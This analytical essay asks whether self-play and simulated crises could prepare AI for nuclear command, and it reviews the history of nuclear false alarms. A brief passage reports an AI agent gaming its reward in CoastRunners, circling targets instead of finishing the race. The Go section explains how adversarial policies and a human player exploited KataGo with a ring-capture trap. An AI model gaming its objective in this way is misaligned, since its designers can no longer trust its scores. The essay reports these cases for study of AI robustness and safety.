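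Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explain that self-play succeeded in chess, Go and poker because it moves towards an equilibrium when well designed. With enough computing, they write, it could in principle solve any finite two-player zero-sum game without human examples.

The proof requires that anything that hurts A helps B. That isn't true of two drivers meeting on a narrow road. They pass safely if both keep left or both keep right, so each habit is an equilibrium, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right. Equilibrium theory expects the second driver not to break a shared habit, because the crash would hurt him too, but if he does break it, the first driver is still hurt. A program that learned to drive by meeting copies of itself could have a perfect record and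 still crash the first time it met a driver from a country where people keep to the other side.

Nuclear crises are not zero-sum, since both sides can lose. A rival leader who makes a terrible mistake may ruin both his own country and his opponent's, and an equilibrium strategy does not protect against that.

### Diplomacy, and habits that people don't share

Researchers can measure this problem with the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players write their orders in secret and reveal them together, and an attack often succeeds only if another unit supports it with an exactly matching order. In the "no-press" version, players may not talk, so they signal their intentions through their moves. Only one player can win outright, but any two can gain together at the expense of the rest, so the two-player guarantee doesn't apply.

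In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained a program called DORA entirely by self-play. They first tried it on a two-player variant, France against Austria, where the guarantee holds. DORA averaged 87% in 26 games against top human players, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck.

In the full game, seven equally good players would average 14.3% each. A single DORA playing against six copies of SearchBot, a program that had learned from human games, scored 11%. General weakness doesn't explain that score, because a single SearchBot playing against six DORAs scored only 1.1%. Each program did well when the others played the way it did, and badly when they didn't.

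A second training run of DORA strengthens the case. The researchers used the same rules and method but a different random starting point. When one DORA from one run played among six from the other, it scored 7.5% or 3.2%, depending on which run the single player came from. Players from each run did well among their own copies but could not work with players from the other run. The rules of Diplomacy don't determine which set of habits is right, so chance events early in training seem to have settled which habits each run learned.

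A year later Bakhtin and colleagues used human games to fix this. They first trained a network to imitate people's moves, then ran self-play with a penalty for straying too far from the imitation. Each player in training tried to maximise

*u* − *λD*(**π**, **τ**)

where *u* is the ordinary score, **π** is the player's own set of move probabilities, **τ** is the set that imitates people, *D* measures how far apart the two sets are, and *λ* sets how heavily that distance counts. With *λ* at zero this is ordinary self-play, and with a very large *λ* the player just copies people. The researchers drew *λ* at random for the players in training, so the program met some opponents who played much as people do and others who strayed further in search of points. The program itself then played with a low *λ*.

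The researchers tested the resulting program, Diplodocus, in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each game had one program and six people, and nobody knew which player was the program. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27% and 26%, the two highest averages among the 43 participants with at least five games. They ranked first and third by Elo rating, which also tries to correct for opponents' strength and the country each player was given. DORA averaged 13% and ranked 32nd by Elo. The margins of error are too wide to show that Diplodocus beats the best human players, and the researchers don't claim that it does. Three experts also reviewed games without knowing which program was which, and all three chose a version of Diplodocus as the program they would most like to cooperate with.

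A program that started from human play and then trained by unrestricted self-play scored 15% against a mixed group of other programs, while the better version of Diplodocus scored 29%. The first program's play drifted away from human habits as training went on, so preventing that drift required using human examples throughout training.

This repair needs a large record of people playing the same game. The Diplomacy researchers set aside about 630 human games just to test how well their programs predicted human moves. No list of nuclear crises has close to that many entries.

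### How to beat a superhuman Go program

The guarantee holds in Go, but only for a player that has reached an equilibrium. Go has around 10¹⁷² possible positions, and a program can visit only a tiny fraction of them. A program could therefore beat every human champion and still have weaknesses that self-play never exposed.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for such weaknesses in KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. They froze KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, only to beat it. The adversary practised against KataGo instead of itself, starting with early, weak versions and moving on to stronger ones. It could get the KataGo network's response to any position, but had no access to the numbers inside the network.

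The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training with 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary won by leading KataGo to pass while the adversary was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked this by forbidding KataGo to pass until passing could no longer change the result, and repeated the training.

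The second adversary exploited a more serious weakness by steering KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. For most of the game KataGo estimated its chance of winning at more than 99%, and often the estimate fell sharply only one move before the capture. The adversary won all 1,000 games against KataGo without search, and 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make it much stronger than any person. The adversary still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes more than an hour per move on good home hardware.

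The adversary plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. One of the researchers, a strong player, studied the adversary's games and learned to use its strategy without computer help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, a lead that would almost certainly let a human professional beat anyone.

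Secrecy would help protect a nuclear system from this kind of attack. The researchers had unlimited access to a frozen copy of their target, which a state would try to prevent. When the adversary played two other strong programs that it had never trained against, it won only 6.1% of games against one and 3.5% against the other. But people who understood the adversary's strategy did much better, and players have since used it to beat at least four Go programs besides KataGo. Lowther and McGiffin's 2024 design relies on several algorithms agreeing before the system acts, but several separately built Go programs had the same blind spot, and a person could exploit it in all of them.

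KataGo had also been public for three years by then. Professionals and enthusiasts used it constantly as a practice partner, yet as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness.

### Three attempts at a defence

KataGo's developer then started a small share of the program's practice games from positions where the trap was already under way. Later versions easily beat the original adversary. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it began winning again with a slightly different ring.

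Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence and two others. The second was an arms race of nine rounds, in which they trained an attacker to beat the defender and then the defender to beat the attacker. The final defender beat every attacker it had trained against, but often lost to newly trained ones. For the third, they replaced the program's neural network with a quite different type, a vision transformer, but ring attacks beat that as well.

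The table gives attackers' win rates against the original program and the first two defences. The first three rows come from Wang and colleagues and the others from Tseng and colleagues.

| Version of KataGo | Positions it examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
| May 2023, with practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
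| December 2023, with more of this practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023, against a new trick without rings | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024, with more practice again | 65,536 | 56% |
| After the nine-round arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| After the arms race, against a fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |

With the defences, attacks take more computing to find and generally succeed less often when the program searches deeply. Wang and colleagues thought it plausible that much more training of this kind could make exploiting KataGo take too much computing to be practical, and versions released since May 2024 may hold up better. But the new attacker in the last row needed less than 5% of the computing that had gone into the defender, and a human beginner can learn to avoid the ring trap from a short explanation.

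Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, because a program that meets only opponents with its own strength and way of reasoning is unlikely to explore positions that such opponents never create. They infer this by elimination, having ruled out one type of network as the cause, so it remains unproven. But the same thing happened in two-player Diplomacy, where an opponent trained specifically to exploit DORA won about 90% of its games against it, even though DORA had beaten top human players.

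Go should be one of the easiest games in which to build a program without such weaknesses, because the rules are exact, each player has a limited set of moves, and practice games are very easy to run. In nuclear command, the adversary is a state that has strong reason to search for a weakness and isn't limited to a fixed set of legal moves. A low error rate in tests would be little evidence of safety against such an adversary, because it would choose the rare input on which the system fails.

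### Tasks with answers a computer can check

Self-play has since spread from board games to language models, the programs behind chatbots. These models first learn from a vast amount of human writing, so they don't start from random play. Developers then improve them with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens the behavior that scored well. In self-play, one copy of a model might set problems for another to solve, or two copies might play a game in text.

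Unlike AlphaGo Zero, a language model would not begin practice with random choices, because it has already learned from human writing, including Cold War histories, deterrence theory and officials' memoirs. It can imitate how strategists reason, but those strategists had no nuclear wars to learn from either.

Practice can take a model beyond what it has read only if its attempts are scored reliably. For some tasks a computer can do the scoring, by comparing the answer to a mathematical problem with the known one, running code against tests, or checking each line of a proof written in a formal language. Even these checks can miss mistakes, since code can pass every test and still contain an error, and a valid proof may establish something slightly different from what its author meant to prove.

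Some jobs in nuclear command have results that can be checked. Warning crews who sort heat signatures soon learn what each launch was. Software can also check whether a strike plan sends two missiles to a silo that planners have removed from the target list.

Self-play alone can't show whether a particular message to Moscow would calm a crisis. Developers could ask people, or another model, to grade such messages, and train on the grades. The model would then get better at writing messages that the graders like, but the graders can only guess how the Russian government would respond.

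## Whether simulation can replace experience of nuclear crises

Simulated crises could provide the practice that history hasn't. Whether they would be good enough depends on what exactly is missing. When Lowther and McGiffin wrote that nuclear conflict has no iterative learning process, they ran together four separate claims:

- There are no outcomes to train on, because no two nuclear powers have fought a nuclear war.
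- Nobody can start again after a serious error.
- People don't agree on how to score the outcomes.
- Nobody can check whether a simulated crisis unfolds as a real one would.

A simulator can easily play out a nuclear crisis and restart it, but it doesn't provide an agreed way to score the outcomes. Running it more often also can't show that those outcomes are realistic.

### Outcomes and restarts

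Governments have real experience of a few dozen crises in which somebody might have used nuclear weapons, and warning crews have dealt with false alarms. But every warning of a mass nuclear attack so far has been false, so a program that dismissed all of them would have the same perfect record as an officer with excellent judgement. The difference between the two would appear only during a real attack.

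Researchers can now use language models to simulate nuclear crises in large numbers. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had models lead opposing states through such crises. He points out that models can play thousands of games, producing data that would otherwise take decades of observation or very expensive experiments with people. Leo Keay makes a similar case in *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for RUSI, a London defence think tank. He argues that nuclear theory has always rested on a few historical crises, theoretical models and a limited number of war games. He gave a language model military doctrine, historical cases and findings from war games, then had it weigh escalation against restraint in hundreds of runs, including some set in an American war with China over Taiwan in 2030.

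All those runs show what follows from the simulator's assumptions. If the simulated Chinese leaders are more cautious than the real ones, ten thousand runs will only make the wrong answer more precise. Keay reports that exercises with people led him to the same conclusion as the model, that nuclear use is most plausible when a state is losing a war but not facing destruction. This agreement is weaker support than it looks, because he had given the model findings from war games, and the model and the people probably drew on much of the same writing about strategy.

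A program can restart a simulation however many cities it loses, but in the real world, starting again after an error depends on the error being small. Two RAND researchers, Kalra and Paddock (2016), describe in *Driving to Safety* how this works for self-driving cars. By 2015 Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. Trained drivers nearly always sat ready to take over, and engineers could work out afterwards what the car would have done without them. Nuclear commanders could copy part of this by running a new warning system alongside the old one, with no link to the weapons, and comparing its judgements with those of the crew. The new system's mistakes in peacetime would then be harmless, but it would still have no experience of a real war until one began.

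Restarting a simulated crisis without real consequences also requires keeping the simulation separate from the real world. In 2026, that separation failed in several AI laboratories' evaluations.

### Putting a number on disaster

A program can't learn from simulated outcomes until its designers have scored them, and even a very small game shows how much the scores matter. Two states, A and B, are in a dispute, and each must stand firm or back down without knowing the other's choice. The table gives A's score first and B's second.

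| | B backs down | B stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| A backs down | 0, 0 | −1, +1 |
| A stands firm | +1, −1 | −*C*, −*C* |

*C* is how much a state loses in a disaster, as a multiple of what it gains by winning the dispute. It must be greater than 1, or standing firm would always be the better choice.

Suppose B stands firm with probability *p*. If A backs down, its average score is −*p*. If A stands firm, its average score is (1 − *p*) − *Cp*. The two are equal when

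1 − *p* − *Cp* = −*p*, which gives *p* = 1/*C*.

The game is in equilibrium when each side stands firm with probability 1/*C*, and this is the only equilibrium in which they behave alike. Disaster occurs only if both stand firm in the same crisis, which happens with probability 1/*C* × 1/*C* = 1/*C*². Both states would be better off if they always backed down, since each would get 0 instead of an average of −1/*C*. But if A knew that B would always back down, A could get +1 by standing firm.

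| Value of *C* | How often each side stands firm | Disasters per crisis | Chance of at least one disaster in 30 crises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% | 26% |
| 30 | 3.3% | 0.11% | 3.3% |
| 100 | 1% | 0.01% | 0.3% |

If the designer sets *C* at 100 instead of 10, disasters become a hundred times rarer. No one can tell from history which number is right, and more history wouldn't help much, because no one can observe how many cities an alliance is worth. A state that keeps nuclear weapons to deter others wouldn't want to make *C* enormous either, because the system would then almost never stand firm, and a rival who found this out could win every dispute.

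The game leaves out nearly everything that happens in a real crisis. The two sides don't communicate, each moves only once, and their stakes are equal, so the 1% figure is not a forecast. But a more realistic simulator would need many more scores, each as open to dispute as *C*.

Designers can also get the score wrong without noticing. In 2016 OpenAI trained a program to collect points in CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. The program scored about 20% higher than human players by circling and hitting the same three targets, even though its boat caught fire and never finished the race. The mistake was easy to see because boats in a race are supposed to finish. If a strange strategy scored highly in a nuclear simulator, its designers would find it much harder to tell whether they had discovered something about deterrence or made a scoring error.

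Evaluating a finished system raises the same difficulty. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested language models on 151 scenarios written by international relations specialists. Each scenario came with a fixed list of options but no correct answer, so the researchers could measure how often a model chose a nuclear threat or strike, but not whether those choices were correct.

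### Perfect records on both sides

The crisis game has two more equilibria. In each, one side, A or B, always stands firm, and the other's best reply is to back down. Training can easily end in one of these.

Suppose *C* = 10 and Country A builds a simulator containing its own system and a simulated rival. Early in training, the rival stands firm in 8% of crises. A's system averages −0.08 by backing down and 0.92 − 0.80 = +0.12 by standing firm, so training makes it stand firm more often. Once it does so in more than 10% of crises, the simulated rival scores better by backing down, which increases what A's system gains by standing firm. By the end of training, A's system always stands firm and the simulated rival always backs down, so A wins every simulated crisis.

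Country B trains its own system in the same way, against a simulated A that learns to give way, and B also wins every practice crisis. When the two real systems meet, both stand firm, and every crisis ends in disaster, compared with 1% of crises in the symmetric equilibrium. Neither country was seeing any disasters by the end of its training.

Each country trained its system against a rival that had adapted to that system, but the real rival had adapted to a different one. Neither country made a programming error. Agents from two training runs of the Diplomacy program DORA failed to cooperate for a similar reason, even though the runs differed only in their random starting points. Two governments would also differ in their data and assumptions, and each would hide its system from the other.

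If the simulated rival had started out standing firm in 12% of crises and A's system in only 5%, A's system would have learned to back down through the same process. But a government would probably retrain a system that gave way in every exercise, whereas it would have less reason to look for a fault in one that won every exercise.

### Checking the simulator

Engineers can check some parts of a nuclear simulator thoroughly. They can compare simulated flight paths with missile tests, simulated radar returns with recorded ones, and the simulated time for a message to reach a submarine with the time a real one takes. They can't do this for the other government's next move, which matters most in the crisis game.

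One possible test is to hold back some historical crises and see whether the simulator reproduces them. With only a few dozen crises, many different simulators could reproduce the peaceful endings and still make completely different predictions about what happens after a nuclear strike. The test is even less useful for a simulator built on a language model, because the model's training text includes histories of how the Cuban missile crisis ended.

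Designers can also ask experts to check their scenarios. For their benchmark, Jensen and colleagues had two further specialists in international relations review each scenario, and military officers then judged a subset and found all of those valid. This is a reasonable way to check that a situation could arise. But the benchmark ends with a decision and doesn't simulate the consequences. If it did, the officers would have had no experience of nuclear war to judge them by.

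A system trained on an unrealistic simulator will face distribution shift, a difference between the situations it was trained on and those it meets in use. Suppose the designers assumed that telephone links always work, because broken links were hard to model, and that a rival government in their simulator stops responding only when it is preparing to attack. In a real war, a government may stop responding because somebody has cut the cable. The system would still produce an answer, possibly with high confidence, and nothing in the answer would reveal that its training had never included a broken link.

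### How many trials would be enough

Suppose the designers could define a failure and wanted to show that their system fails in fewer than 1% of crises. Kalra and Paddock give the formula for a test with no failures. If a system succeeds with probability *R* in each trial, it passes *n* independent trials in a row with probability *Rⁿ*. To reach a confidence level *L*, a tester needs

*L* = 1 − *Rⁿ*, or *n* = ln(1 − *L*) / ln *R*.

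With *R* = 0.99 and *L* = 0.95, *n* is 298.07, so the tester needs 299 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the total rises to 473.

| Failure rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Trials needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

Rarer failures require longer tests. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock calculate that self-driving cars would need to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that they are at least as safe as human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. They conclude that test-driving alone can't demonstrate that the cars are safe enough.

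A computer could easily run 299 simulated crises, but making them independent is hard. Replaying one crisis with small changes mostly tests the same thing again. Jensen and colleagues turned their 151 scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing the country and adding sentences, and collected about 380,000 answers from eight models. But they treated the scenario as the unit of analysis, because answers within one scenario tend to be correlated. Only 76 of the scenarios concerned escalation. Even if a model had handled all 76 perfectly, that would rule out only failure rates above about 4%.

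Repeating a scenario still helps show whether a success was luck, because a system that behaves sensibly once may do something else when asked again. In the same benchmark, a model gave the same answer in all five runs on only 43% of escalation prompts, although only the order of the options changed between runs.

In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, Strigini (2025) explains that the car calculation assumes that neither the system nor how people use it changes. A software update breaks that assumption, and in the nuclear case, so does a new government in Moscow. He also thinks it more realistic to ask how much failure-free driving adds to developers' existing confidence, because he doubts that anyone would build a self-driving car without taking many precautions first.

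Prior confidence in a system can greatly shorten the test it needs. Suppose engineers are 90% sure that a system is sound, meaning that it fails once in 10,000 crises, and think there is a 10% chance that it has a serious flaw and fails in 5% of them. A flawed system would pass 100 trials in a row only 0.6% of the time. If the system passes 100 faithful trials, the chance that it has the flaw drops from 10% to about 0.07%.

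Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the simulator leaves out the conditions that trigger the flaw. A flawed system would then pass all 100 trials about 10.5% of the time, and a system that passes them would still have a 1.2% chance of having the flaw. A million more clean trials couldn't bring that chance below 1%, because nearly all the remaining doubt is about the simulator. These percentages are invented, but any fixed doubt about the simulator sets a similar limit. To lower it, engineers need evidence from outside the simulator.

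### Leaders have not practised either

No president or general has experienced a nuclear war between two nuclear powers, and presidents don't usually take part in exercises that simulate one. A system trained on thousands of simulated crises would have had far more practice than the person it advised. If a lack of real trials disqualified a decision-maker, nobody would be qualified to command nuclear weapons.

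The human record in nuclear crises is also limited evidence of reliability. By the same formula, thirty crises without a nuclear war would rule out only failure rates above about 10% per crisis. Even that assumes the crises were independent and equally dangerous, which they weren't. People may fail much less often than that, but there have been too few crises to prove it.

An AI's inexperience alone is a poor reason to prefer people, but there are better ones. Leaders have been lied to, have bluffed and have seen frightened advisers make mistakes, and some of that experience carries over to a nuclear crisis. They also want to live. Chatham House's *Too Close for Comfort* (2014), a study of cases in which nuclear weapons were nearly used, concludes that individual decisions, often against protocol, prevented their use on several occasions. This evidence is biased, because a case in which an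 officer broke protocol and started a nuclear war would not appear in a study of near misses. Still, officers trained in the same way can disagree, while identical copies of a program given the same data will tend to make the same mistake.

Simulated practice may also do harm by making governments too confident in a system. The two systems in the crisis game had won every rehearsal, and their governments would have seen that record when deciding how far to trust them. A president who has never rehearsed at least knows that he lacks practice. Human inexperience is a good reason to compare people and machines in the same exercises and to use simulations to prepare leaders, but it doesn't show that a machine would make the better decision in a war.

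### Real launches and imagined rivals

The shortage of experience is much less serious for sensors. If a warning crew sees one real launch a day, a new system can complete 299 trials in about ten months without a simulator. Even if it raised no false alarms in those trials, its true rate could still be close to 1% per launch, or three or four false alarms a year. Ruling out a rate above 0.01% would take 82 years at that pace, though engineers could speed this up by replaying old recordings. The trials would also include no mass attack. Real data can support using a machine to sort ordinary launches, and people can keep checking its work every day.

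Designers can rely less on any one simulator of the rival's decisions by building many with different assumptions and choosing the strategy whose worst result is least bad. This is known as worst-case or robust optimisation. In the crisis game, let *C* be 100 and suppose the designers know only that the rival stands firm in between 2% and 30% of crises. Backing down loses at most 0.3 on average, while standing firm can lose 29.3. Under this method, the designers would choose backing down without needing to know the exact rate.

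Now another rival is added to the list, one that gives way to a state that stands firm but attacks any state that backs down. The attack is scored at −100, which becomes the worst result of backing down. The worst result of standing firm is still −29.3, so the recommendation switches to standing firm. Believers in strict deterrence worry about this kind of opponent, while their critics think it is rare. Worst-case optimisation doesn't settle their dispute, because they still have to agree on whether to include the aggressive rival, even though they no longer have to agree on how likely it is.

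Varied simulators are more useful for finding out which conclusions depend on which assumptions. For example, a simulation can show before a real crisis that a plan works only if the rival always answers the telephone. This use needs much less accuracy than training a machine to decide, because a simulated crisis can reveal a weakness in a plan even if the crisis is unlikely to happen. Keay wants to use simulators this way and describes his aim as exploration, not prediction. He would leave nuclear decisions to people, and Payne writes that nobody is proposing to give them to language models.

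### Trials without errors

Some organisations do dangerous work for years without the disasters they would normally learn from. The political scientists Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini studied several, including aircraft carriers and air traffic control, and described their way of working as "trials without errors". *High reliability organizations* (2019), an essay on this research, lists features that such organisations seem to share. Their leaders put safety first, independent channels back each other up, and the people closest to a problem have authority to act. The organisations also train constantly, study near misses, and imagine failures that haven't happened yet.

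Nuclear forces can also learn in this way, without a city being destroyed first. After the US Air Force mishandled six nuclear warheads in 2007, it changed its rules for handling the weapons and began labelling those in storage hangars with placards.

An aircraft carrier's crew lands real aircraft on a moving deck, in bad weather and at night, and learns from each landing. But a missile crew has only rehearsed its procedure and never carried it out in a nuclear war, so it can become very good at the procedure without learning whether the procedure is right. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, argue more broadly that findings about high-reliability organisations have limited use for complex, high-risk systems.

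Scott Sagan, a political scientist who uncovered near-accidents with American nuclear weapons, doubts that the organisations in charge learn as well as the optimists hope. He gives three reasons in the abstract of *Limits of safety* (1995). Extra safety devices often create hidden common-cause failures. The parts depend on each other so closely that one failure quickly causes others. And people's own interests limit what they learn from accidents. For example, a commander whose unit nearly caused a disaster may want to conceal it. Craig, reviewing Sagan's work on the Cuban missile crisis in *Testing Organisation Man*, takes it to show that accidents are likely to cause a nuclear war eventually.

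In a passage from his 1993 book, quoted in Milan's *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*, Sagan writes that the military commands performed "with less success than we knew" but with more than anyone should have expected. He blames the limits of organisations in general for the failures, not incompetence. A machine wouldn't escape those limits, since the same organisations would choose its training data, investigate its errors and decide whom to tell about them.

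Secrecy makes learning harder still. Chatham House notes that governments often play down accidents or withhold the details, which prevents outsiders from correcting the biases that people inside an organisation share. A speaker at a National Academies workshop on early signs of accidents explained that many near misses go unreported even without secrecy. People can also draw the wrong lesson from the ones they do report. Before the space shuttle *Columbia* broke up in 2003, NASA managers dismissed a foam strike during its launch because earlier shuttles had survived being hit by debris, although those near misses could have been taken as evidence that the danger was real.

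The same workshop discussed a more careful method, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses for power stations. Analysts look for events that could have led to reactor core damage and estimate how likely the remaining safeguards were to fail. Suppose a reactor has one serious pump failure every ten years, and each of two independent backups fails once in 100 attempts. Analysts would expect all three to fail together once in 100,000 years, and they can test the backups to check their figures.

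To estimate the risk of a mistaken nuclear launch, analysts could count false alarms and test how often radar corrects a satellite error. They would also need the probability that a president, told with high confidence that missiles are coming, would order a launch. No president has faced that decision, and an exercise can't reproduce the fear of a real attack. If analysts guess 1 in 10, their estimate of the risk is a hundred times higher than if they guess 1 in 1,000, however well they have measured everything else.

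## The historical record of false alarms and automated launch systems

Between January 1979 and June 1980, American warning crews held 147 conferences to evaluate possible missile threats to North America. They held another 3,703 routine ones, mostly because a sensor had picked up something plainly harmless or because someone had adjusted a sensor. According to the Senate report *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), if doubt persisted, a threat assessment conference would bring in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a missile attack conference would bring in the president. Four alarms in those 18 months led to a threat assessment conference, but nobody had ever held a missile attack conference.

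These stages show roughly how close a false alarm came to a launch decision. By that measure, the famous American cases were less dangerous than popular accounts suggest.

### The moon and a falling rocket

On 5 October 1960, a new radar at Thule in Greenland picked up strong echoes from the rising moon and reported a missile attack to NORAD. A radar calculates distance from the time an echo takes to return. A pulse takes about two and a half seconds to travel to the moon and back, and by then the radar has sent others. If the computer matches the echo to a later pulse, it places the object much too close.

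The machine could not take into account that Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev was in New York that week for a United Nations meeting, which made it an odd time for Moscow to attack. Accounts of the alarm differ, but no one was close to a decision to launch. *The Moon and Nuclear War* (Wright, 2015) gives the alarm's certainty as 99.9%, and Gulf News' *The Sun, the Moon and a 46-Cent Chip* reports that NORAD went to its maximum alert level. Time's *Reaching for the Moon* describes a "frantic flap" but reports that the air bases were still waiting for a red alert. *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the National Security Archive's collection of declassified documents with commentary, says that officials quickly understood the report was false.

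A less famous false alarm better shows how it feels to have only minutes to respond. On 3 October 1979, a radar on the West Coast reported that a submarine had fired a missile that would land 150 nautical miles off Oregon. Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, describes listening on the telephone as NORAD repeated that it had "high confidence in the system", and wondering how to use the remaining four or five minutes. Odom was military assistant to Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. The duty officer at the Pentagon considered bringing in Brzezinski and the defense secretary, but decided against it because no second radar had confirmed the track and the predicted time of impact was passing.

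The radar had detected a real object, a spent rocket body falling out of orbit. NORAD was therefore right to be confident that its equipment was working, but it still didn't know whether the object was a weapon. Odom noted that he could have put the president on the line instantly, but that the data were too uncertain for a confident decision.

Crews also know the order in which different sensors should detect an attack. In June 1978, an alarm came from a radar that would normally see missiles near the end of their flight. Odom (1978) told Brzezinski in *Daily Report Item* that this made an attack very unlikely from the beginning, before anyone had found the computer error responsible.

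### A test that escaped and a 46-cent chip

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens showed a Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles, by the National Security Archive's count. NORAD was testing software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data crossed into the live display. The press mistakenly reported that somebody had loaded the wrong training tape, and the story is still usually told that way. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that his staff could not reproduce the failure.

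The false attack looked realistic because its designers had meant it to. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979), a set of memos for Carter, explains how officers recognized it as false. The Pentagon and the Strategic Air Command (SAC), Strategic Command's predecessor, received some sensor data directly rather than through NORAD's computer. Within a minute, officers there noticed that NORAD's display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, while the satellites and radars, all working normally, showed none.

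Harold Brown, the defense secretary, wrote that a threat assessment conference took less than six minutes to establish that the reported attack was false. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* gives eight minutes. In the meantime, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president aboard. Kimball (2019) writes in *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* that bomber and missile forces went on full alert, but Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level. Brown wrote much closer to the event, though he was reporting on his own department.

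He also told Carter that new rules had made a recurrence impossible. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records two recurrences within four months. On 5 March a radar's computer processed a simulated target as real, and the next day an operator in Australia set a switch incorrectly and sent out test data as real. Crews recognised both errors quickly and no forces moved. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate test computer, but its superiors had refused for lack of money.

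A faulty 46-cent chip caused the false alarms of June 1980. NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to show that the lines were working. These had the same format as a real attack report, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. At 2:26 in the morning on 3 June, the chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos. SAC's screens showed two submarine-launched missiles, and soon afterwards 200. Officers telephoned NORAD, which had nothing on its own screens, because the error entered the messages after its computers had finished analysing the data and it had no display of what it was sending.

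The officers had reason to disbelieve the numbers because the sensors had detected no attack, the reported launches followed no sensible pattern, and different command posts were receiving reports of different attacks. SAC's bomber crews started their engines anyway, since standing instructions required it after any indication of an attack. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) records that 32 minutes passed before the conference ended, and that the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after its officers learned of the conference.

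Engineers then installed software to detect the error if it happened again. It did on 6 June, but the software missed it, and the bomber crews started their engines again. According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD was running the equipment in the same configuration at the time to reproduce the fault. The suspect chip did not fail in later tests, a 
statement Carter marked with an exclamation mark in Brown's report.

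In the best-known story from these years, told by Robert Gates, who later became defense secretary, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive's 2012 account places the call in November 1979, while Kimball dates it to June 1980. June fits better, because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and filled screens with numbers made of twos and zeros, like Gates's 2,200. Gates also mentions exercise tapes, which were part of the November alarm, so he may have merged two events. He does not mention that the duty officers had doubts from the first minutes.

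Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war. The documents mostly support this conclusion, at least for the peacetime conditions in which the alarms happened. Sagan, as summarised by the National Security Archive, objects that the same errors might have led officers to launch the bombers if they had happened during a political crisis or alongside a Soviet missile test. The Soviet Union could also have reacted to the American precautions. When reporters asked about such a chain reaction, a Pentagon official could only say he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as his own.

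These cases are weaker evidence for human judgement than they seem. Officers exposed the errors of 1979 and 1980 by comparing NORAD's display with the sensors, which a few lines of software could also do. But the officers did this even though no one had predicted the fault, while the software written for this exact fault failed three days later. Hart and Goldwater also wanted to keep the people who judge whether an attack is happening separate from those who respond to it. The automatic mode that Lowther and McGiffin propose would combine the two jobs.

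### Petrov's five missiles

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was commanding a bunker south of Moscow where staff checked warnings from the Soviet Union's new early-warning satellites. The computer reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, conclude that sunlight reflected from high clouds probably caused the false alarm. Soviet engineers had arranged for the satellites to view the American missile fields at a shallow angle, so that the atmosphere would absorb stray sunlight. But near the equinox, the sun, a missile base in Montana and the satellite could line up, and high clouds above the base could then reflect far more sunlight into the sensor than the engineers had planned for. The following year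 the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same fields from a different angle.

Petrov doubted the alarm mainly because he expected the United States to start a nuclear war with a massive strike, and he thought nobody would start one with five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* adds that ground radars showed nothing. That was weak evidence in the first minutes, because missiles would not yet have risen above the radars' horizon. Satellites gave Soviet leaders up to 30 minutes of warning and radars about 15, so waiting for the radars would have used up about half the time.

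His reasoning was sound, but it depended on a guess about American strategy. An enemy who wanted to kill the Soviet leadership before a larger attack might have begun with a handful of missiles, and by the same reasoning he would have dismissed them as a false alarm.

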